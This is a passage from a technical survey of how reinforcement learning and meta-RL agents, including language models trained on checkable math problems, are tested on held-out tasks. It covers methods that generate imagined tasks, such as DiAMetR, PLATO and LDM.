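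Pan also tested a program that tracks the probability of each candidate rule. It starts with all the candidates equally likely and lowers the probability of any rule that mispredicts an update. It then picks the action that should bring the row closest to the goal, with a bonus for actions that help identify the rule. The program succeeded in 27.3% of episodes on the training rules and 20.2% on the held-out ones, well above every learned agent.

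Pan concludes that better inference of the rule raises the scores but does not close the gap. The tracker's results suggest another explanation for the gap, which is that the held-out rules are harder. The tracker has no policy to overfit, so the training rules can influence it only through its list of candidates. Pan tried one list with the training rules and another with all the rules, but does not say which produced these scores. If it was the full list, no test rule was new to the tracker, and its entire 7-point drop came from the greater difficulty of the held-out rules.

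An exhaustive search of the 16-cell version, meant to check that the tasks are solvable, found that every rule it covered was. The search cannot have covered all 256 rules with the same goal, because rule 255 sets every cell to 1 at every update, so the row never reaches all zeros. The check also does not extend to the 32-cell row used in the main experiment.

(Pan also reports the average share of wrong cells at the end of an episode, as a finer measure than success. These averages contradict the other results. On the training rules, DQN finished with at most 10% of the cells wrong in 13.2% of episodes, which means its average cannot exceed 0.88, yet the reported average is 0.927.)

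### Novelty and difficulty

Of the 30 held-out rules, 22 are chaotic. This imbalance is a by-product of sampling for variety; Pan did not choose the rules for their difficulty. But because the test rules differ from the training rules in difficulty as well as novelty, the drop in the table combines the effects of both.

Pan's experiments show how much difficulty can affect scores. In its run on the held-out rules, the planner solved one of the two stable rules, one of the six periodic ones and none of the 22 chaotic ones. Pan also trained and tested each agent on the same 32-cell rule, so that nothing was new. The two DQN variants with altered observations always solved rule 0 and never solved the chaotic rules 30 and 110. They also failed on rule 204, where the agent only has to switch off the 1s, so weak learning probably also contributes to the low scores throughout.

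Difficulty alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose an agent solves 15% of episodes on non-chaotic rules and none on chaotic ones, whether or not it has trained on them. If half the training rules are chaotic, it solves 7.5% of episodes on the training rules and 4% on the held-out rules, of which only 8 in 30 are non-chaotic. This drop is slightly larger than DQN's.

One way to separate the two effects is to train other agents directly on the held-out rules and measure their success rate. Pan's list of reference scores has a row for such agents but gives no success rate. Another way is to compare training and test rules of the same type, or to pick the test rules at random so that the types balance out on average. Pan repeated the test with three random splits and reports the success rates on the held-out rules, but not how far they fell below those on the training rules.

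### Whole games

In the benchmarks described so far, the agent's goal stays much the same from task to task. XLand, which DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team presented in 2021, also varied the goal. Its tasks were games in a 3D world, and agents received a description of the goal. Kirk and colleagues list it as one of five environments that vary the dynamics, rewards, starting states and observations. DeepMind did not release XLand, so other groups could not repeat the tests. XLand-MiniGrid later provided a simplified version on a 2D grid.

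*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 2,500 distinct games that people wrote for other people. The games come from over 26,000 shared files for PuzzleScript, a free game engine in which designers describe grid puzzles as short lists of rules. The box-pushing game Sokoban needs only one rule: if the player moves towards an adjacent crate, the crate moves too. *PuzzleJAX* runs the games fast enough for reinforcement learning. They all use the same kind of observation and the same actions, so one agent could train on some of them and be tested on the rest.

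None of the published experiments held games out of training. The reinforcement learning agents trained on one game at a time, using that game's own levels, and many struggled even on those. In the platform game *Atlas Shrank*, the reward depends on the distance to the exit. The agent learned to stand directly below an exit several floors up, where any route to the stairs would first take it further from the exit. Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of moves in order of length, completely solved half of the selected games. If an agent cannot solve its training games, its scores have little room to fall on new ones, so for now a held-out test would mostly produce scores near zero.

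Anyone who runs such a test must also decide when two games are different. The collection leaves out a game only if its text exactly matches another's. *Sokoban Match 3*, one of the selected games, is Sokoban with an extra rule that makes three crates in a line disappear. If one of these two games were used for training and the other for testing, the test game would be out-of-distribution by the strict definition, but the agent would already know most of it.

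### Buildings

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its generator produced 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types. The agent controls equipment such as fans and dampers, with 2 controls in a house and 36 in a medium-sized office. The benchmark has four settings, which change the reward, the building's dynamics, the set of controls, or the type of building. In the last setting, an agent might train on small offices and then have to control a medium-sized one.

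In the published experiment on dynamics, Taboga and colleagues trained 100 specialist agents, one for each of 100 test houses. They also trained two general agents on the training houses, one of which received facts about each house, such as floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the general agent with these facts did better than the one without them. Both general agents kept the temperature near the target in most houses but failed badly in a few.

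The specialists, each trained on the house it was tested on, show how well each house can be run. The cellular automaton benchmark lacks this experimental control. The specialists did consistently well on all 100 houses, so the general agents failed because they did not transfer what they had learned, not because some houses are uncontrollable.

However, these houses come from the training distribution. Taboga and colleagues generated one large set of buildings and held out 10% in each location for testing. Like Procgen, this split tests on new draws from the same generator, but here the tester can see what differs between two buildings. A second experiment trained one policy on four building types and tested it on 20 unseen buildings, where it beat a conventional controller in some cases. The benchmark also defines tests on building types absent from training, but Taboga and colleagues report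 no results for them.

### Changing only the reward

None of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed varied only the reward. Their survey covers zero-shot tests, where the agent cannot discover a new goal by practising, so the designer has to communicate it. Individual experiments in meta-reinforcement learning, such as the robot's search for a hidden goal, do vary only the reward, because the agent can discover the goal by exploring.

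The goal setting of *Building2Building* was designed to fill this gap. The building and its controls stay the same, and the reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left(T_z - T_z^{\text{target}}\right)^2 - w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E}$$

where $Z$ is the number of heating zones, $T_z$ the temperature in zone $z$, $E$ the energy used, and $\tau_E$ the average use of a conventional controller. The weight $w_E$ is either 0 or 0.5. The target temperature is either a constant 21°C, or dependent on whether people are present, or random. Combining two weights with three kinds of target gives six tasks.

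Even here, the reward does not always change alone. In the tasks with changing targets, Taboga and colleagues give the agent two extra signals per zone, one for the target and one for whether people are present. An agent that moves from a constant target to a changing one therefore faces new observations as well as a new reward. Switching the energy penalty on or off changes only the reward, as does moving between the two kinds of changing target. These pairs of tasks could be used to test a change in reward alone, but in the published results the agents trained separately on each reward function, and none faced a reward it had not trained on.

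### Mathematics problems for language models

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem is a short task in which the model writes a solution and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. The task parameter consists of the problem's template and the numbers in it.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 such templates across six areas of mathematics and used them to hold out problems in three ways.

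*Exploratory* tests use harder problems from the same template. The model trains on complexity levels 1 and 2 and is tested on higher levels, which is extrapolation along an ordered parameter. *Compositional* tests require two skills that the model practised separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of a polynomial. This resembles combinatorial interpolation, except that the model has to use the two skills together, not just one after the other.

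*Transformative* tests look like the training problems but need a different method. In one example, the model trains on cubic equations that it can solve by trying out a finite list of fractions. The test equation is

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0,$$

for which that list contains no solution. Substituting $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into a quadratic equation in $t^5$, and the real solution is $2^{3/5} - 2^{2/5}$. In the terms of the previous section, the parameters have changed only a little, but the behaviour has to change completely.

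Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. The model did best on harder versions of familiar problems, but results varied widely by subject. On logic puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 points at the trained difficulty levels and 53 points at higher ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but even after training on levels 1 to 4, the model scored only 3% at level 5.

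Combined skills improved much less than the separate ones. Training raised the score on rotated polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but most combinations gained only a few points or nothing, and the best gained 15. Scores on the transformative problems mostly stayed near zero, but on those about matrix rank the score fell from 70% to about 40% after training. This was probably because training had reinforced an approach that did not suit them.

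That initial 70% also shows a limit of any such test, because the tasks were held out only from the reinforcement learning stage. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may include the same kinds of problem, so the tester knows only part of its training range. The robot in the disc had no earlier training. The results also come from brief training of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which showed the same patterns, so they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

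### Later results with the same three tests

Poor results on combined skills may be specific to mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the three tests to programming, using models that write simulations of bouncing objects. After training on separate features, such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity, the model wrote fully correct programs for 60–70% of combinations that were not in its training, compared with almost none before training. Programs may be easier to combine than mathematical arguments, because code for gravity can often be added to code for a moving box without changing either. Scores again stayed near zero on the transformative problems, which needed a new kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

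*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model's results problem by problem on 100 transformative problems from OMEGA, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The model solved 42 before any reinforcement learning, so those were already within its reach. No version of the model solved 34 of the others. That leaves about 24 on which reinforcement learning could make a difference, so the average over all 100 moves very little even when training helps.

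The latest OMEGA scores are not comparable with those of 2025. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the worked solutions that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 solved 45.4% of 500 held-out problems within 64 attempts each if it had imitated varied solutions, and 39.4% if it had imitated similar ones. The 500 problems came from the pools that OMEGA labels out-of-distribution, and the reinforcement learning stage trained the model on other problems from those same pools. The comparison between the two sets of solutions is still fair, but neither score measures performance outside the training range.

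### Holding out kinds of problem

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, hold out whole task generators. Their library has more than 100, each with a program that checks the answers, in categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several generators from one category and tested it on another from the same category.

Scores rose in all five categories, including from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 52.3% to 59.7% on algorithmic problems. In games, the score rose from 0 to 3.3%, which Stojanovski and colleagues take as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities. This is weak evidence for that claim, because the test had 50 problems and 3.3% is fewer than two solved per run. Each category also had only one held-out generator, so the results may depend on which one was chosen.

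Gains across categories were often larger than gains within a category. Training on algorithmic problems raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points but lowered the score on visual pattern puzzles by 2. The within-category and cross-category tests used different problems, and their algebra baselines alone differ by 19 points, so the larger gains may not mean that training on a different category helps more than training on the same one.

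Part of the gain may come from learning the answer layout rather than from better reasoning. Training included a bonus for laying out the answer correctly, and the model learned this quickly. The test scores exclude the bonus, but a correct answer in the wrong layout may still be marked wrong. If so, learning the layout would raise the score in every category. A baseline score of 0.8% in geometry would fit this explanation. Training a model with the layout bonus alone would show how much of the gain comes from learning the layout.

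Tests on problems from outside the library gave mixed results. Training on the mathematical generators raised Qwen's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, which is less than the statistical error.

Newer libraries are larger and meant mainly for training. *RLVE* (2025) contains 400 environments, and *TRON* (2026) has 520 for reasoning about images. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chains environments so that the answer to one problem becomes the input to the next, and a program can still check the result. If every answer could serve as an input, 400 environments would give up to 160,000 ordered pairs. This growth makes it harder to hold tasks out of training. A tester who removes one of 400 environments has to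 make sure that none of the other 399 teaches the same skill. Once a model has trained on chains of environments, an unseen chain is no longer a new kind of task.

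## Sampling reward functions from a learned generative model

A generative model of tasks can produce reward functions that nobody wrote, so testers aren't limited to holding out existing tasks. DiAMetR, a method by Ajay and colleagues, fits such a model to experience recorded on the training tasks. It then draws latent vectors from a shifted distribution, decodes them into reward functions, and trains policies on those functions.

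### From recorded play to a reward function

DiAMetR first trains an ordinary policy with RL² on the real training goals and records the episodes. Ajay and colleagues then fit the encoder and decoder to about a million steps from these recordings, or 5,000 episodes for the four-legged robot.

An unstructured decoder, like the one in the first section, is a general-purpose neural network. It has to learn from examples that the reward is 1 near one place and 0 everywhere else. The records contain no rewards outside the disc, so the data don't determine what the network outputs there for an unfamiliar latent vector.

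The main version of DiAMetR therefore builds the form of the reward into the decoder. For each recorded episode, the program averages the states in which the robot received a reward, which gives roughly the goal's position. The encoder compresses that position into a latent vector $z$, and a network $g$ turns $z$ back into a position. The predicted reward then follows a fixed formula:

$$r_\omega(s,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert M \odot (s - g(z))\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

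The mask $M$ keeps only the relevant parts of the state, such as the robot's coordinates, and $\sigma$, which training adjusts, sets the width of the rewarded area. The reward is 1 at the decoded goal and falls smoothly towards 0 around it. Training minimises the error in the goal position, the error in the rewards and the usual penalty for encodings far from the bell-curve prior. (An episode in which the robot found nothing has no rewarded states to average, so it cannot help to fit this model.)

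The structured decoder's formula applies everywhere, so the reward for a goal decoded at radius 0.6 has as clean a peak as the reward for one at radius 0.3. DiAMetR did worse on the shifted test goals when Ajay and colleagues used an unstructured decoder instead. The structured decoder has this advantage because its designers built in the assumption that every task is to reach a location. The same assumption prevents it from generating any other kind of task.

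### An adversary with a widening limit

To imagine goals outside the disc, DiAMetR replaces the prior with another bell curve, $q_\phi(z)$, whose centre and spread $\phi$ can change. A second learning process, the adversary, adjusts $\phi$ to find reward functions on which the current policy does badly. The policy and the adversary pull in opposite directions:

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\omega\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)},z\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\,\|\,q_\phi\big)\le\epsilon$$

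Here $\theta$ denotes the policy parameters, and $k$ is the number of episodes per task. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the adversary's bell curve has moved from the prior, and $\epsilon$ limits that movement.

Training repeats three updates. First, the robot improves its policy by practising in the real simulator, with decoded rewards in place of real ones. The adversary then shifts its bell curve towards latent vectors that gave low returns. Finally, the program adjusts a penalty on the adversary, raising it if the bell curve has moved beyond $\epsilon$ and lowering it otherwise.

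Ajay and colleagues set nine limits $\epsilon$, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and train a separate policy for each. The policy for $\epsilon = 0$ is the ordinary one. If the latent vector had a single coordinate, the largest limit would let the adversary stretch the bell curve to about 3.5 times its original width. The limit applies to latent vectors, so it does not directly restrict how far the decoded goals lie from the disc.

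In the general statement of the method, the adversary maximises regret, but in the working algorithm it minimises return, which is easier because it does not require knowing the best achievable return on an imagined task. The difference matters when a goal is too far away to reach. No policy can collect a reward there, so the regret is zero and choosing that goal does not help to maximise regret. It is, however, the best available choice for minimising return, and only the limit $\epsilon$ discourages the adversary from choosing it.

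### Why DiAMetR trains several policies

A policy prepared for distant goals spends time searching for them, so it takes longer to find nearby ones. Ajay and colleagues calculate how much worse a policy performs when it is prepared for the wrong amount of shift, using the simplified explorer from the first section, which searches at random until it finds the goal.

Suppose again that half of all possible goals lie inside the usual region and half outside, and that 20% of the test goals are outside. According to their formula, an explorer trained for 1% outside needs 71% more episodes than one trained for the correct share, while one trained for an even split needs 11% more. But if 1% of the test goals are outside, the even-split explorer needs 67% more episodes than the best one. No single policy is good in both cases, and the tester may not know in advance which case applies.

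### Choosing a policy during the test

DiAMetR chooses among the policies by trying them on test tasks. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to discover which of several slot machines pays best. Each policy corresponds to one machine. Each trial runs one policy on one task from the test distribution (for two episodes, in the case of the four-legged robot) and records the average return.

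Thompson sampling determines which policy to run next. In the standard version, the program keeps a probability distribution over each policy's average return, draws one value from each distribution and runs the policy with the highest draw. It therefore gives policies with uncertain returns some trials and soon stops running clearly poor ones. Ajay and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which runs each policy with a probability proportional to its estimated return. Taken literally, that rule would keep running a policy with half the best policy's estimated return half as often as the best one, however long the selection lasted. Their claim that the selection converges on the best policy holds for the standard rule.

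The selection lasts 250 trials, or 100,000 steps for the four-legged robot. After that, the chosen policy can solve a new test task within its normal two episodes. The final scores therefore measure few-shot performance on individual goals, but only after DiAMetR has had considerable experience of the test distribution.

### Maps of 10,000 imagined reward functions

To show what the adversary has produced, Ajay and colleagues draw a latent vector, decode it and calculate the reward at every point of a grid on the floor, which runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. They do this for 10,000 latent vectors and plot all the rewards on one map, with a red circle around the training disc. They make a map for each of several values of $\epsilon$, and the maps show more imagined goals outside the circle as $\epsilon$ increases.

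The structured decoder gives every reward function a single peak, so the brightness at a point reflects how many imagined goals lie near it. The map would be harder to interpret with an unstructured decoder, because a faint glow outside the circle could come from a few sharp peaks or thousands of blurred ones, and the only way to tell which would be to inspect the reward functions individually. Even with the structured decoder, the map does not show any imagined goals beyond the edge of the square.

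The decoded goal positions could also define valid test tasks. A tester could take a decoded position at radius 0.6 and put a real goal there in the simulator, which would avoid any error in the decoded reward. But a tester who already knows that the tasks differ only in goal position can choose positions directly, without a generative model.

### Results on hand-set rings

Ajay and colleagues did choose the positions directly, setting every test ring by hand. The main experiments used four environments:

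| Environment | What varies | Training range | Outermost test ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | distance to goal | 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.7 |
| Robot arm finding an object | distance to object | 0 to 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | distance to target | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Simple robot in wind | wind speed | 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

The experiments compared DiAMetR with RL², variBAD and HyperX, which encourages the agent to visit new states during training. Each experiment used four random seeds. The other methods received 250 trials of extra training on the test distribution to match DiAMetR's 250 selection trials.

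On the training range, DiAMetR matched or beat the other methods. All the methods' returns fell as the rings moved outwards, but DiAMetR's fell much more slowly, so its lead grew with distance. For the goal-reaching robots, part of the fall occurs because the robots have farther to travel. HyperX did badly on the outer rings despite its wider exploration. It visited new places during training but never had to reach a goal in them.

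The extra training hardly changed the other methods' scores, but it added only 250 trials to the original 37,500, an increase of less than 1%. Every method gets the same amount of test experience in this comparison, but choosing among nine finished policies takes much less experience than retraining one. DiAMetR also used more training before the test. For the four-legged robot, each of its policies trained for about 15 million steps, roughly as long as the single policy of another method. A fairer test of the imagined goals would give RL² the same total amount of training, perhaps split across nine policies with different random seeds.

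Some of DiAMetR's advantage comes from having policies with different limits. Ajay and colleagues tried fixing the policy in advance, with either a middle or a wide limit. The wide-limit policy did worse when the shift was small, and choosing a policy during the test gave better results overall than either fixed policy.

The shape of the hand-set test ranges also affects which method looks best. One variant of DiAMetR makes each policy specialise in a narrow band of imagined goals by rejecting latent vectors that were likely under the previous policy's adversary. When the test goals lay on rings around the training disc, this variant beat standard DiAMetR and took a simple point robot to nearly every goal. Ajay and colleagues then tested it on full discs of increasing radius. Even on the largest disc, with radius 0.7, 71% of the goals lay within the training radius of 0.5. A policy specialised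 in an outer ring was of little use there, and the variant did no better than RL², while standard DiAMetR did best.

### Reweighting real training tasks

An in-support shift requires no imagined tasks, so DiAMetR handles it by changing how much each training task counts. If task $i$ has a weight $w_i$, its new probability is

$$q(\mathcal{T}_i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The adversary gives more weight to tasks on which the policy does badly, but the new probabilities can differ from uniform by at most $\epsilon$. The nine values of $\epsilon$ range from 0 to 0.4. All the rewards and dynamics are real, so they contain no decoder errors.

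The robot's training goals in these experiments follow an exponential distribution, with many close to the start and a few very far away. About 8% lie beyond radius 0.5, which is about 16 of the 200 training tasks that Ajay and colleagues used. The widest limit would let the adversary raise these tasks' share of training from 8% to almost half. But the expected number of tasks between radii 0.65 and 0.7 is less than two, and the adversary can only reweight existing tasks, so it cannot add goals in directions that the sample missed.

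DiAMetR again matched or beat the other methods on the outer rings. Its lead was smaller when the reward at every step depended on the robot's distance to the goal, and there one policy with a middle limit did as well as choosing among all nine. This is probably because such a reward guides the robot to a distant goal without a search.

Later work predicts which tasks to prioritize before running them. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses the training history to choose the next batch of tasks, both for robot control and for language models that train on problems with checkable answers.

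### Imagined dynamics

When tasks differ in their dynamics, DiAMetR's decoder predicts the next state instead of the reward. In the wind environment, the goal stays in one place, and the robot has a single episode of 25 steps to get there through an unknown wind. The model again has a structure that suits the task:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + Wz$$

The function $f$ predicts the movement that all the tasks share, and $Wz$ adds a push that depends only on the latent vector. Doubling $z$ doubles the push, so the model can simulate a stronger wind than any in training. DiAMetR outperformed the baselines here too. The formula would not suit a robot with a heavier torso, because the effect of extra mass depends on what the robot is doing.

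Errors in imagined dynamics can also build up, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. When only the rewards are imagined, the real simulator still moves the robot, so a wrong reward at one step does not corrupt the physics of the next. Ajay and colleagues leave more complex changes in dynamics to future work.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, use a decoder that predicts rewards and next states together. When they encoded the decoded data, they often got a latent vector very different from the original. Their method, TAVT, penalises this difference during training, which makes the imagined data consistent with the encoder, although the imagined task can still be physically wrong.

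### Pushing latent vectors outwards

PLATO, which Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) present in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the adversary with a fixed rule. It learns entirely from recorded data. For each training task it takes the latent vector $z_i$ and pushes it directly away from the centre of all the training vectors:

$$z_i^{\text{new}} = z_i + \alpha\,\sigma_d\left(\frac{d_i}{\bar d}\right)^{2}\hat n_i$$

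Here $d_i$ is the distance of $z_i$ from the centre, $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the average and spread of these distances, $\hat n_i$ is the outward direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. A vector at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance.

Ten separately trained decoders then predict what happens over a few steps in the new task. Where their predictions differ, the data probably don't determine the outcome, so those steps get less weight in training the policy. In one family of hopping-robot tasks, the predictions differed thirteen times as much on held-out tasks as on training tasks.

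PLATO uses its imagined rewards only to measure disagreement. It scores imagined actions with a value function (an estimate of future return) trained only on real data. When Jeong and colleagues also trained the value function on imagined data, returns on held-out tasks fell in all six environments they tried. That experiment added imagined rewards and imagined next states together, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

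The outward push relies on held-out tasks having latent vectors farther from the centre than those of training tasks. In three of the four families that Jeong and colleagues checked, they were 8% to 24% farther. In the fourth, where a walking robot's mass varies, they were 13% closer. PLATO still had the highest return there, so its success does not depend entirely on pushing in the right direction.

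PLATO had the highest average return on held-out tasks in all eight families. The largest gain was for a walking robot under unfamiliar friction, with a return of 649 against 454 for the next best method. On two families with a four-legged robot, however, PLATO did worse than a robot that never moved would have, if the published returns follow the stated reward formulas without rescaling. In one, the test goals lie 1.6 units from the start, and the reward at each step is minus the sum of the distances to the goal along the two axes, with small penalties for effort and contact. A robot that stood still for all 200 steps would have a return between −453 and −320, depending on the goal's direction, before any contact penalty. PLATO's return was −472. In the other, the robot must walk in a new direction and earns 1 point per step for staying upright. Standing still would earn about 200, while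 PLATO's return was 139.

A robot-arm test avoids this problem by counting successes. PLATO reached 53% of held-out goals just outside the training region, compared with 43% for the best competing method.

### Rewards as weighted sums

You and Kurniawati (2025) point out in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* that variational autoencoders can suffer from *posterior collapse*, in which the latent vector carries little information about the task. The decoder would then turn every latent vector into much the same reward function. Their method, GLiBRL, instead predicts the reward as a weighted sum of learned features, and the weights identify the task. This form lets GLiBRL recognise the agent's current task by calculating exactly how probable each set of weights is, given the rewards so far. A variational autoencoder only approximates this probability. Drawing new weights would produce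 new reward functions, but You and Kurniawati do not train on such tasks.

MetaBFM, the method of Grigsby and colleagues, does train on a wide range of weighted sums. It learns features $\varphi(s)$ of the environment without needing any reward labels, and trains one policy for many rewards of the form

$$r_z(s) = \varphi(s)^\top z.$$

At test time, it finds the $z$ that best fits the rewards received so far and acts accordingly. The range of rewards it can handle depends on the features and on the vectors $z$ used in training, not on a model fitted to the training goals.

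This helped on the tests that the standard agent had failed. MetaBFM did much better on the missing quadrant of goals and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on only three at a time. Its two-legged walker also learned to walk backwards and crouch. These results came from a setting that relies on the fitted $z$. A setting that follows the trained reward signal worked better on familiar rewards. Grigsby and colleagues chose between the settings by hand, whereas DiAMetR automates its choice.

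MetaBFM failed in both settings on five held-out tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. Grigsby and colleagues then gave it the simpler new objective of moving the arm to a hidden position that it had visited while exploring, and its performance improved over many episodes. MetaBFM could therefore pursue a new objective that required familiar behaviour, but it did not learn the new manipulation skills.

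### Learned distributions over simulator settings

DiAMetR's adversary can only shift and stretch a single Gaussian. If the Gaussian is wide enough to produce distant goals in every direction, it also produces goals near the centre, so the ring-specialised variant must reject some of the latent vectors. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against Gaussian priors more generally, because they force distinct kinds of task into one smooth space.

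A *normalizing flow* can represent distributions with more complicated shapes. It passes samples from a simple distribution through a series of reversible transformations, so a program can still calculate the exact probability density of each result. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) uses a normalizing flow as an adversary that generates task parameters people can understand, such as a mass or a goal position, instead of latent vectors.

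*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) also learns a flow over robot simulator settings, but with the opposite aim. Its flow favours settings in which the policy earns high rewards, while a bonus for variety keeps the distribution broad. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a flow to 25 simulator parameters for heating control and gradually widens the distribution as the policy improves.

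These flows generate settings for a real simulator, so there is no decoder that could produce false rewards or physics. But they can vary only what the simulator's designers made adjustable. For example, if the simulator has a setting for mass but none for the goal, the flows cannot produce a new objective.

Even tasks with correct rules may be impossible to complete. *DRED* (2024) generates new game levels with a variational autoencoder and keeps a level only if the agent has solved it at least once. This works well for training because the agent does not waste practice on impossible levels. Filtering test tasks this way would defeat the purpose of testing, because it would also discard every solvable level on which the agent always fails.

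## Making new tasks by mixing known ones

DiAMetR makes new tasks by widening a distribution over latent vectors, and PLATO does so by moving individual vectors outwards. LDM (Lee and Chung) mixes the latent vectors of several training tasks. If one task rewards walking east and another rewards walking north, an equal mixture should reward walking northeast, and other proportions should give other directions.

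### How LDM builds a mixture

LDM runs 16 copies of the agent in parallel, all with the same policy. Fourteen of them practise on real training tasks. While a copy plays, an encoder turns its experience so far into a latent vector $z_t^{(i)}$, which changes as the copy finds out more about its task. The other two copies practise on imagined tasks. The latent vector of an imagined task is a weighted sum of the $n = 14$ real ones:

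$$\hat z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, z_t^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \beta u_i - \frac{\beta-1}{n}$$

The numbers $u_1$ to $u_n$ come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters set to 1, which makes every combination of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 equally likely. The researchers choose $\beta$.

Suppose $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and the Dirichlet draw is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Doubling each number and subtracting 1/4 gives the weights (1.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05), which still add up to 1. A weight can be as low as −0.25 (from a draw of 0) or as high as 1.75 (from a draw of 1), and at least one weight is negative in seven draws out of eight. With $\beta = 1$, the weights equal the draw, so they stay between 0 and 1 and the mixture is an ordinary weighted average. Raising $\beta$ to 2 moves the mixture twice as far from the equal-weight average of the four tasks.

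A copy with an imagined task still moves in the real simulator, but at each step LDM replaces the real reward with one that the decoder predicts from the mixed latent vector. The mixture weights stay fixed while the agent plays all its episodes on the imagined task. The 14 latent vectors keep changing, however, so the imagined reward function also changes until the other copies have worked out their own tasks. After that, it stays fixed, as it should within a single task.

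Unlike the formula, the implementation gives each coordinate of the latent vector its own set of weights. A mixture can therefore take one coordinate mostly from one task and the next mostly from another. Even with $\beta = 1$, it can land outside the convex hull of the training tasks, and the only guarantee is that each coordinate stays within its training range. This might be an advantage if LDM's latent coordinates capture separate aspects of a task, because a mixture would then combine an aspect of one task with an aspect of another. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that latent coordinates do this in a different encoder, studied on robot-arm tasks.

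### Why the decoder needs dropout

Averaging the reward functions themselves is simpler, and it works for walking directions, as the Meta-DT example showed, but not for hidden goals. If two tasks each give a reward of 1 in a different cell of a grid, their average gives ½ in both cells and nothing in between. Mixing latent vectors can produce a goal in between, but only if the decoder has learned how the goals are arranged.

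By default, the decoder doesn't learn to predict rewards at new goals. In Lee and Chung's main experiment, the agent searches a 7 × 7 grid for a hidden goal. Some of the 18 training goals are near the start and others are far away, with 27 test goals between these two groups. No training task gives a reward in any of the 27 test cells, so a decoder that predicts no reward there, whatever the latent vector, makes no errors on the training data. Mixed latent vectors then produce high rewards only at the training goals.

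LDM prevents this with *dropout*, which sets a random part of a network's input to zero during training. On the grid, LDM drops 70% of the decoder's information about which cell the agent has entered and leaves the latent vector intact. The decoder often cannot identify the cell, so it has to rely on the latent vector to predict the reward. Its predictions become less precise, and it predicts some reward in the test cells.

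Without dropout, LDM was only slightly better than RL² on the test goals. Results improved as the dropout rate rose, but at 90% the decoder had too little information to learn well. Dropout alone was not enough, because training became unstable when Lee and Chung applied it to RL², which has no imagined tasks.

These experiments do not show how much the mixing contributes. The imprecise decoder gives the test cells some chance of a reward even before the agent has explored, when there is little to mix. Training on imagined tasks decoded from unmixed latent vectors would show how much of the benefit comes from dropout alone.

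### Results on the grid

The agent had four episodes of 30 steps to find each goal and return to it. One episode is too short to visit every cell, but two are enough. LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average over eight training runs. VariBAD did as well as LDM on the training goals but failed on most of the test goals. RL²'s test return was high early in training but fell as its policy became more specialised in the training goals.

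In one example, the LDM agent checked the training goals first and then the test cells. From the second episode on, it walked straight to the goal. It behaved like the robot in the first section, which moves outwards when it finds the disc empty. This strategy is rewarded in training once training includes imagined goals outside the training set.

Lee and Chung also tried Mixreg, which uses the same kind of weights to mix the agent's observations and rewards directly. It did better than RL² but worse than LDM, which suggests that mixing latent vectors works better than mixing observations and rewards. LDM missed eight goals on average, even though all the test goals lie between groups of training goals.

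### How far the mixtures reach

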